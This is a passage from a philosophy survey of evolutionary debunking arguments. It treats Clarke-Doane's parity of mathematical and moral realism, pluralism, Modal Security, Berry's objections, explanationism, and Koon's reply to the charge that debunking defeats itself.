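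The exemption leaves the reliability challenge partly unanswered. If arithmetic has only one subject matter, we can't explain the safety of our arithmetical beliefs by saying that the alternatives would also have been true. Evolution may be enough to make our beliefs about small sums safe, if an explanation of our true beliefs about how many lions there are can be extended to beliefs about numbers. But it is hard to see how evolution could have made us right about the consistency of PA, which concerns infinitely many possible derivations.

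Clarke-Doane's defence is that we can't even state the reliability challenge intelligibly without some objective arithmetic. That is a good reason to believe in arithmetic, but Clarke-Doane himself insisted against Quine that a reason to believe something does not explain how we come to be right about it. The defence does show that nobody can use the challenge against this part of arithmetic without relying on that same arithmetic. Moral realists can't obviously say the same about morality. In the book, Clarke-Doane similarly concedes that the arithmetic we need for reasoning about logic may have a better claim to empirical support than the rest of mathematics.

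### The new open question argument

A moral realist could also try pluralism, the view that every coherent moral theory is true of some properties. If we had held different principles, we would then have had true beliefs about something very like rightness. This view is in one respect easier to accept than pluralism about sets, because it requires only additional properties, not additional objects, and on many views there is a property for almost every predicate.

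Clarke-Doane thinks that moral pluralism could make our moral beliefs safe but would leave open what to do. Suppose that in some situation we ought to kill one person to save five. If pluralism is true, there is also a property, ought*, which people could use to guide, praise and blame conduct much as we use ought, and we ought* not to kill the one. We might know both facts and still have to decide whether to do what we ought or what we ought* to do, since we can't do both. With the Parallel Postulate, no such decision remains once we have said that it is true of one kind of line and false of another.

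The argument that knowing what we ought to do never settles what to do runs like this:

1. If knowing that we ought to kill the one settled whether to do it, it would still settle this after we learned some further fact.
2. Suppose we learn that we ought* not to kill the one.
3. Now the question whether to kill the one is open.
4. So knowing that we ought to kill the one did not settle it.

The first premise resembles weakening, the rule of logic that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Clarke-Doane admits that the rule doesn't strictly apply, because a decision is not a proposition. New information also often reopens a reasonable decision. But this is less of a problem if "ought" means what we ought to do all things considered, since that judgement was supposed to account for every relevant fact.

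Clarke-Doane calls this the new open question argument, after G. E. Moore's claim that we can know every descriptive fact about an act and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane adds that we can know it is good and still wonder whether to do it. Following Allan Gibbard, he concludes that we settle what to do by forming an attitude closer to an intention than to a belief. On this view, practical questions are objective because we can only do one thing, however many moral facts there are. If the facts settled these questions, pluralism would make them no more objective than the question about parallel lines. So Clarke-Doane accepts realism about mathematics but denies that its questions are generally objective, while he rejects realism about practical questions but considers them objective.

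Eklund thinks this establishes less than it seems to. Even if I have to do exactly one thing, it doesn't follow that only one thing would be correct, and another person facing the same choice might decide differently. The mere existence of a rival property also doesn't disturb our deliberation. For example, we could define ought+ to apply to everything we ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday, but nobody wonders whether to do what they ought+ to do. Eklund suggests that the pluralist needs rival concepts with the same role in guiding action as our own, and it is less obvious that there are any.

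### McGrath and Williamson

Sarah McGrath argues that some familiar facts settle questions of this kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that the fact that something will happen doesn't imply that we ought to expect it, so it is unclear why that fact should settle what to expect. This reply is not very convincing, since someone who knows that it will rain already expects rain. But McGrath's example doesn't help the moral realist much either, because expecting rain is roughly believing that it will rain, and killing someone is not a matter of believing anything.

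McGrath also suggests that "ought" may have no rivals, just as some philosophers think that there is no property similar to consciousness that a creature could have instead. Clarke-Doane answers that even if there were no rivals, we could still ask whether to guide our behaviour by what we ought to do. To decide to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can save him, but we don't need to know that helping would be good. McGrath allows that deliberation may work like this, and that the job of moral theory may be to explain why the things to do are the things to do. Clarke-Doane thinks that moral theory would then be no more practical than psychology.

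This reply is more radical than the original argument, because it makes pluralism unnecessary. Clarke-Doane (2026) takes the same position in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the view that we often state mind-independent truths about value and know many of them. Williamson can establish this fairly easily, because he thinks any normative predicate corresponds to a property. If two communities use "good" for different properties, both may be stating mind-independent truths. Clarke-Doane agrees, but points out that the communities could know everything about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one.

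Clarke-Doane borrows Eklund's reply to the suggestion that one of the two properties is more natural, in the sense that it marks a deeper division in reality. Suppose two communities like different foods, and what one community calls "tasty" has a more natural basis because its members like food containing a particular chemical element. That wouldn't show that its members have better taste.

A defender of Williamson could instead hold that there is no gap, because knowing what you ought to do just is having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane responds with a dilemma. If "settle" stands for a factual relation, there will be a rival relation, settling*, and we can ask whether to settle the question or settle* it. If "settle" expresses a commitment, we can stop asking, but only because we have made a commitment rather than learned a fact.

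### Berry's pluralist answer for morality

The philosopher Sharon Berry denies the gap on different grounds in *Metaethical Deflationism, Access Worries and Motivationally Grasped Oughts*. Berry argues that we understand the all-things-considered "ought" partly by following a rule against accepting "I ought to do this" without intending to do it. The rule makes allowances for weakness of will and tragic dilemmas. Similarly, we understand "and" partly by not accepting two sentences while rejecting their conjunction. We can follow the rule for "ought" by first deciding what to do and then adjusting our claims about what we ought to do.

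If so, someone who competently accepts that they ought to kill the one has already settled the question. Berry thinks that when we find another community's moral practice attractive, we may start to reconsider whether we ought to kill the one, rather than remain sure that we ought to and wonder whether to do what we ought* to do instead. Berry adds in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* that having to take a stand doesn't commit us to thinking that our stand fits reality better than other people's.

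Having removed that obstacle, Berry offers a pluralist answer to the reliability challenge for morality. If we had used "ought" in a different but coherent way, we would have expressed truths about a different concept. This view differs from traditional moral realism. In Berry's example, Pierre is so apathetic that nothing moves him to act. Most of us can truly say that Pierre ought to save a drowning child, but he could not truly say "I ought to save that child", because his "ought" expresses a different concept.

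Clarke-Doane's dilemma applies to Berry's proposal too. An intention settles what to do, and the belief about what we ought to do follows from it. But Berry can accept this, since she never claims that facts about what we ought to do guide our decisions. By 2026, Clarke-Doane grants that there are such facts. They still disagree about whether someone can competently judge that they ought to do something while leaving open whether to do it. Neither view gives the traditional realist the fact she wanted, one that settles what everyone is to do.

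### Berry's case against parity

Berry argues in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt* that we have a reason to treat mathematics and morality differently, because traditional moral realists cannot adopt Berry's pluralism. Mathematicians are free to study almost any coherent structure. They could study the natural numbers without 17, for instance, if they chose new answers for the sums and products that used to equal 17. They would be studying something less interesting, but they would not be making a mistake about the ordinary numbers. But if another community calls different acts "permissible" than we do, and uses the word to guide action as we do, moral realists think that we disagree with that community about a single question and that at least one side is wrong.

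The mathematical realist therefore has to explain only how we come to choose coherent descriptions and work out what follows from them. The moral realist also has to explain how we chose the right one from all the coherent ways of dividing acts into permissible and impermissible.

Berry doesn't need to exempt arithmetic, because she appeals to PA2, a version of the axioms of arithmetic in second-order logic. Any two structures that satisfy PA2 have the same form. So if PA2 is coherent and we accept it as our description of the natural numbers, every question about them has only one right answer, including questions whose answers nobody can prove. Our reliability about arithmetic then depends on our reliability about what is logically possible.

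Berry suggests that we could have acquired this from experience with ordinary things. When we see people or objects arranged in some way, we learn that such an arrangement is possible. We can also learn what is impossible. With three toppings to choose from, people can order 2³ = 8 different sundaes, counting the plain one. Nobody finds a ninth, and the same limit applies to three coin tosses, or to any three properties that things may have or lack. It is simpler to conclude that a ninth combination is logically impossible than that a separate law of nature prevents it in each case. We can then extend the principles that work for small collections to infinite ones, though with less confidence.

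Followers of Kant might propose a similar account of morality, in which immoral conduct involves a kind of incoherence in practical reasoning. Berry finds this much less promising. David Hume's sensible knave, who cheats only when it benefits him and does no great harm to society, seems perfectly coherent. Even if morality did reduce to facts about what we have reason to do, evolution would more plausibly have made us good at choosing means to our ends than at recognising how we have reason to treat other people.

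Berry grants that someone may yet find a different solution for morality, and claims only that it isn't hypocritical to accept mathematical realism while rejecting moral realism because of the reliability challenge. That claim is enough to cast doubt on Clarke-Doane's first thesis, at least if moral realism excludes pluralism. Clarke-Doane himself holds that whether the challenge is equally pressing in the two subjects depends on whether pluralism is equally viable in both.

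PA2 is a weak point in Berry's own argument because it brings back the puzzle about how we know second-order logic. Berry admits that her account of how we could acquire this knowledge is incomplete. If we can't explain how we know what is logically possible, reducing mathematics to logic still leaves mathematical knowledge unexplained.

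## Whether debunking also undermines logic and reasoning

Clarke-Doane's account of the lions and Berry's defence of mathematics both take our knowledge of logic for granted. But our ability to reason evolved too, so we can ask whether the debunker's argument also threatens it. Logic is harder to give up than mathematics, because Field can deny that there are numbers and carry on reasoning as before, but nobody can reason without some rules of inference.

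### Why reliability about logic needs explaining

Joyce asks whether the explanation of our beliefs implies that they are true. Beliefs in logical truths always pass this test, because every explanation implies every logical truth, but Clarke-Doane denies that passing it explains our reliability about logic. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) give an example in *Modal Security*. Suppose you believe a complicated logical truth on the word of an authority who settled the matter by flipping a coin. Your belief passes the test, but you were lucky to get it right.

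Our logical beliefs mostly match the logical truths. Schechter (2018) argues in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?* that this is a striking fact, and that a theory is worse if it has to treat such facts as accidents. If an apparently fair coin landed heads on every prime-numbered flip in a series of a thousand, and on no others, we would suspect that someone was controlling it. Explaining our logical beliefs one at a time wouldn't explain why they mostly match the truths. If a coin landed heads a thousand times in a row, we could in principle explain each flip by the motion of the coin and the air, and still not know why they all came out the same.

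Schechter thinks evolution can probably help explain our logical beliefs. In his sketch, we hold them because we reason by rules that lead from truths to truths, and our ancestors benefited from reasoning reliably. An ancestor might have known that a lion was behind one of two bushes, and that it wasn't behind the left one. If he had concluded that the right one was safe, he would not have lived long. Good reasoning helped because it led to true conclusions about things like lions. Debunkers deny that moral beliefs helped our ancestors by being true, so if the sketch is right, logic is less vulnerable to debunking than morality.

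Field has raised two objections. The first is that the reliability challenge depends on the thought that we would have had the same beliefs even if the facts had been different, and that we can't make sense of this thought for logic. To work out what we would have believed if logic had been radically different, we would have to reason, and we have no idea which rules to use. Schechter replies that the challenge needs only the thought that we could have gone wrong, and that we can easily imagine creatures who reason badly while logic stays as it is.

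Field's second objection concerns the evolutionary explanation. Hearts pump blood and make noise, and we know that selection favoured them for pumping because a silent heart that pumped would have spread, while a noisy one that didn't pump would not. The corresponding traits in logic are accepting the correct logic, whatever it is, and accepting classical logic, which we can assume is correct. Only selection for the first trait would explain why we are right. To separate the two, we would have to imagine that classical logic was incorrect, and Field thinks we can't reason through what would follow.

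Schechter answers that this objection would undermine every evolutionary explanation. We can't separate having a heart that pumps blood from having a heart that pumps blood while classical logic is correct, yet we know what hearts are for. He adds that our ancestors needed only a logic that was roughly correct, powerful enough to be useful and simple enough to use. Intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false, would plausibly have served them too. If evolution could have led to either logic, it presumably selected for what the two have in common. This answer explains why our reasoning is roughly right, but leaves open how we could know that classical logic is exactly right.

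### Modal Security

A belief can pass Joyce's test and still be true by luck, so we need another account of how facts about a belief's origin could undermine it. Clarke-Doane proposes a principle called Modal Security. In his 2016 wording, if information undermines all our beliefs of some kind, it does so by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe, in the senses introduced earlier. The principle doesn't apply to rebutting evidence, and it doesn't require us to give up a belief whenever we doubt its safety or sensitivity.

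If Modal Security is true, the standard debunking argument seems to fail:

1. Evolutionary facts undermine our basic moral beliefs only if they give us reason to doubt that those beliefs are sensitive and safe.
2. Basic moral truths are necessary, so our beliefs in them are sensitive, if only trivially.
3. The evolutionary facts don't suggest that basic moral truths could easily have been different, or that our beliefs about them could.
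4. So the evolutionary facts do not undermine our basic moral beliefs.

The same reasoning protects beliefs about mathematics and logic, but this protection is weaker than it may seem. Someone could defend her theological beliefs in the same way, by arguing that theological truths are necessary and that she could not easily have believed otherwise, and her beliefs could still be false and unjustified.

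Clarke-Doane and Baras later reworded the principle to cover single beliefs instead of whole kinds. In their version, if evidence undermines a belief, it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They dropped the words "does so by", so the principle no longer describes how undermining works, only what must accompany it, and this change helps the debunker.

### The pill and the stuck machine

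Clarke-Doane supports Modal Security with familiar cases. Suppose you learn that you have taken a pill that produces random beliefs about some subject. According to Modal Security, this undermines those beliefs because you could easily have ended up with different ones, most of them false, so the beliefs you have are not safe.

In a harder case, a machine judges whether sentences are logically valid, meaning that logic alone guarantees their truth. You have no other beliefs about validity, and you trust the machine because someone has checked its earlier results. You believe its last five verdicts, all "valid", but then a reliable source tells you that the machine was stuck on "valid" each time. Surely you should stop believing those verdicts. But if the sentences are valid, they are necessarily valid, and a stuck machine could not easily have given a different verdict. It looks as if the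 news undermines your beliefs even though they are sensitive and safe.

Clarke-Doane replies that you could easily have given the machine an invalid sentence, and it would have called that valid too. So even though you could not easily have been wrong about these five sentences, your beliefs about validity are not safe, because you could easily have had a false one. This reply works only if beliefs about validity count as a kind. If we could treat your belief about one particular sentence as its own kind, the news would undermine it without giving you any reason to doubt its safety. Clarke-Doane admits that without a principled way to rule out such kinds, Modal Security may not be viable.

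Since the later principle covers single beliefs, Clarke-Doane and Baras build this reply into the definition of safety. A belief is safe only if we could not easily have gone wrong about similar questions by the same method. For example, if you calculate tips with a bad rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98, your belief about that tip is not safe. They don't define "similar", and they point out that most theories of knowledge also have trouble saying what counts as the same method.

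Schechter offers a counterexample that is harder to dismiss. Suppose that certain claims about necessary truths seem right to you, and such impressions have served you well before. You then learn that you have these particular impressions only because they are a by-product of the easiest way for your ancestors to evolve walking on two legs. This seems to undermine your beliefs, even though, if anything, it suggests that you could not easily have had different ones.

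A defender of Modal Security could say that you were trusting a by-product of walking upright, which is an unsafe method. But a debunker could equally say that in ethics we trust whatever feelings helped our ancestors to breed. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede in a footnote that there will always be some way of sorting methods that makes our moral beliefs unsafe, and another that makes them safe if true. They insist that, however we sort methods, merely learning that the explanation of our moral beliefs doesn't imply their truth gives us no reason to doubt them. This is a good answer to Joyce's argument as it stands, but not to a debunker with more detailed evidence about how our moral feelings evolved.

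### Korman and Locke's dilemma

Korman and Locke (2023) argue in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking* that principles of this sort are either too weak to stop the debunker or too strong to be true. They call a belief secure if it is sensitive and safe. A weak principle says that evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves us unjustified in thinking the belief is secure. They accept this principle but think it doesn't help the realist.

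One argument that our belief that promises create obligations is safe is that promises necessarily create obligations and evolution has given us a stable tendency to think so. The first premise is itself a moral belief, so if the debunker has undermined our moral beliefs, she has also undermined this reason for thinking the original belief is safe. Korman and Locke say that "defeat trickles up". The debunker therefore meets the weak principle's condition.

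A stronger principle would require the evidence to give us reason to think that the belief is insecure. This would block the debunker's argument, because learning how our moral beliefs evolved doesn't show that they are insecure. But the principle gives the wrong result in everyday cases. Suppose Abe tells you that worms are insects, and you believe him only because Ben has vouched for him. Cas, whom you have every reason to trust, then tells you that Ben is unreliable. You should stop believing that worms are insects because you have lost your reason to think that Abe is reliable, even though you have no reason to think that he is unreliable.

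Clarke-Doane and Baras allow for a case like this by adding that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that the debunker can use this clause too, since whatever undermines a belief also undermines the further belief that it is safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras seem to intend that a chain of undermined beliefs must end in a direct reason to doubt that something is safe or sensitive. On one natural reading of "direct", this requirement is again too strong. If you learn that someone bribed Abe to say that worms are insects, your reason to doubt that your belief is safe is indirect, because it depends on your doubt that Abe was saying what he thinks.

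Korman and Locke make a good case that Modal Security doesn't refute the debunker on its own. But this doesn't show that the debunker is right, because defeat can trickle up from our moral beliefs only if something has already undermined them. Elsewhere they argue that our beliefs are undermined once we learn that they have no suitable explanatory connection with the truth. Realists can still ask why such a connection matters if it has no bearing on whether we could easily have been wrong.

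### Believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin (2020) argue in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* that knowing something just is believing it because it is true, a view they call explanationism. They argue that this explains undermining better than Modal Security does. It easily handles the stuck machine, because once you learn that the machine would have said "valid" whatever you gave it, you have reason to think that the truth of its verdicts doesn't explain why you believe them. You don't need to decide which beliefs belong to the same kind.

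Clarke-Doane and Baras suspect that ordinary cases mislead us about the importance of a connection between belief and truth. If you learn that you hallucinated a glass of water, you should stop believing in it, since nothing connected your belief with a real glass. But hallucination is also an unsafe way to form beliefs about glasses, so the case doesn't show that the missing connection matters in itself. They would rather have a safe and sensitive belief with no connection to the truth than a connected belief that is neither.

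What explanationism implies for mathematics depends on what "because" means. If it means that the fact must cause the belief, we have no mathematical knowledge, for the reason Benacerraf gave. If it means only that the explanation of the belief must imply that the belief is true, we would know a logical truth even if we had accepted it from the coin-flipping authority. Explanationists need a meaning between these two, one that allows a truth about numbers to help explain a belief without causing it.

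Even then, arithmetic isn't obviously safe from debunking. If Clarke-Doane is right about the lions, the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 may explain nothing about why we believe it. Explanationism would then count against our knowledge of arithmetic as much as against our knowledge of morality, if we understand both as realists do. If mathematical facts do help to explain physical events, as some philosophers of science think, our knowledge of arithmetic might survive this argument even if our knowledge of morality doesn't. But explanationism would still count against our knowledge of the higher parts of set theory, which physics doesn't use.

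### Vavova's objection and Koon's roulette wheel

Debunkers also have to say what evidence a realist may use in reply. If she could use her moral beliefs, she would quickly conclude that evolution had made her reliable, since it led her to value her children and children are valuable. Debunkers usually reply that once we have evidence against a faculty, we can't use that faculty to show that it is reliable. Koon (2024) defends this requirement in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*. If you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you should set your mathematical beliefs aside while you decide how far to trust that reasoning, but you can still rely on what you know about drugs.

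Katia Vavova, in a 2014 passage quoted by Koon, objects that we can't tell whether we are likely to be mistaken about morality if we may assume nothing about what it is like. To compare the beliefs that evolution favoured with the moral truths, we need some idea of what those truths are. She adds that she also couldn't show that she is any good at dealing with physical objects if she could assume nothing about them. The debunker's demand that we make no such assumptions therefore seems to lead to general scepticism. Field's challenge avoids this because the realist may assume that her beliefs are mostly true.

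Koon argues that we can sometimes learn that we are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. If you found out that swindlers had put a microchip in your brain to give you beliefs about "morphic resonance fields", you would have good reason to distrust those beliefs even if you didn't know what such fields are or whether they exist. Koon's principle applies only when independent evidence suggests that a faculty is unreliable, and we seem to have no such evidence about perception. The principle doesn't require us to prove independently that a faculty is reliable.

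Koon thinks we do have reason to distrust our moral beliefs, and compares evolution to a roulette wheel on which each pocket stands for a different set of moral beliefs. The sets largely contradict one another, so whatever the truth is, most pockets contain many false beliefs, and we shouldn't trust the set the wheel picks for us. Koon makes this comparison because small changes in the starting conditions of evolution can have large effects. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are far more violent. According to the primatologist Richard Wrangham, this is because chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos evolved on the other side of the Congo River, where there were no gorillas. A similar accident might have given us very different moral instincts.

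Unlike Joyce's argument, the roulette argument gives us a reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe, so a debunker who uses it can accept Modal Security. It would also count against our beliefs about sets if we could easily have found other axioms obvious, unless pluralism is true and the rival theories don't really conflict. But the behaviour of apes is weak evidence about the moral beliefs that people hold after reflection. Koon also makes an exception for a few instincts, such as seeing one's own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children, because selection would have favoured them in almost any conditions. These are close to the core beliefs that Clarke-Doane thinks evolution may have made safe, so the argument doesn't threaten all of our moral beliefs.

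Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, extends the doubt from moral judgment to all our faculties. He argues that if naturalism and evolution are both true, natural selection favoured useful behaviour in our ancestors whatever they believed. He concludes that anyone who accepts both has reason to distrust all her beliefs, including her belief in naturalism. Moral debunkers can't doubt all our faculties, because they need to trust the biology their argument depends on.

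### Self-defeat and the rules of reasoning

But debunkers also rely on principles about evidence, such as that we should give up beliefs that we have good reason to think unreliable. Evolution presumably shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason, too. Several philosophers, including Vavova and Selim Berker, have therefore argued that debunking defeats itself. Koon sets out the charge roughly like this, with moral and epistemic beliefs (beliefs about evidence and justification) both understood as realists understand them:

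1. Suppose that the debunking argument undermines our moral beliefs.
2. Then it also undermines our epistemic beliefs.
3. If it undermines our epistemic beliefs, we should not accept the principle about evidence that the argument uses.
4. If we should not accept that principle, the argument does not undermine our moral beliefs.
5. So the argument does not undermine our moral beliefs, which contradicts our supposition.

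Koon first questions line 2, because we know much less about how our standards of evidence evolved than about how morality did. Those standards might have helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or agree with the rest of the tribe. But Koon doesn't rely much on this objection, because selection wouldn't have favoured true beliefs about evidence itself in either case.

Koon's main reply is that line 4 is false. Suppose Eric forms opinions on difficult moral questions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his judgements about what he ought to do or believe. It seems he should give up his new opinions. But by the reasoning above, he should keep them, because the drug also casts doubt on his judgement that he ought to give them up. Koon thinks this is absurd, and that Eric should suspend judgement about all of this. Losing our reason to trust the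 debunker's principle doesn't restore our reason to trust our moral beliefs.

This seems right as far as Eric's moral opinions go, but the example makes suspending judgement look easier than it is. Eric can set his moral opinions aside and still read the label on the bottle and work out what follows. Koon stipulates that the drug leaves Eric's ability to learn about it intact. If Eric also had to set aside the rules he uses to infer from the label that he is drugged, he would have no reason to suspend judgement or do anything else. Koon accepts that Eric can't be rationally confident that he ought to suspend judgement, even though he ought to. Evolution, unlike the drug, has influenced every faculty we could use to learn about its influence.

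Jack Woods uses a similar point to separate logic and elementary mathematics from morality. We need the first two to decide which explanation of our beliefs is best, so an argument against them that appeals to the best explanation would undermine its own premises, while a similar argument against morality would not. Schechter replies that a good argument can undermine its own premises, as when we assume something to show that it leads to a contradiction. More importantly, the reliability challenge needn't target the truth of our logical beliefs. We can keep every rule of logic and conclude that logic doesn't hold independently of us, or that some other part of our picture of the world is wrong.

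Koon offers the debunker a similar reply. The charge of self-defeat assumes realism about evidence, which most debunkers reject. Street, for example, thinks that facts about what we have reason to believe depend on us in much the same way as facts about value, so it is not mysterious that we know some of them. Koon concedes that anyone who debunks moral realism while remaining a realist about evidence is inconsistent, and that the two kinds of realism are probably either both true or both false. A debunker who follows Street must therefore accept that whether fossils are good evidence for evolution ultimately depends on us.
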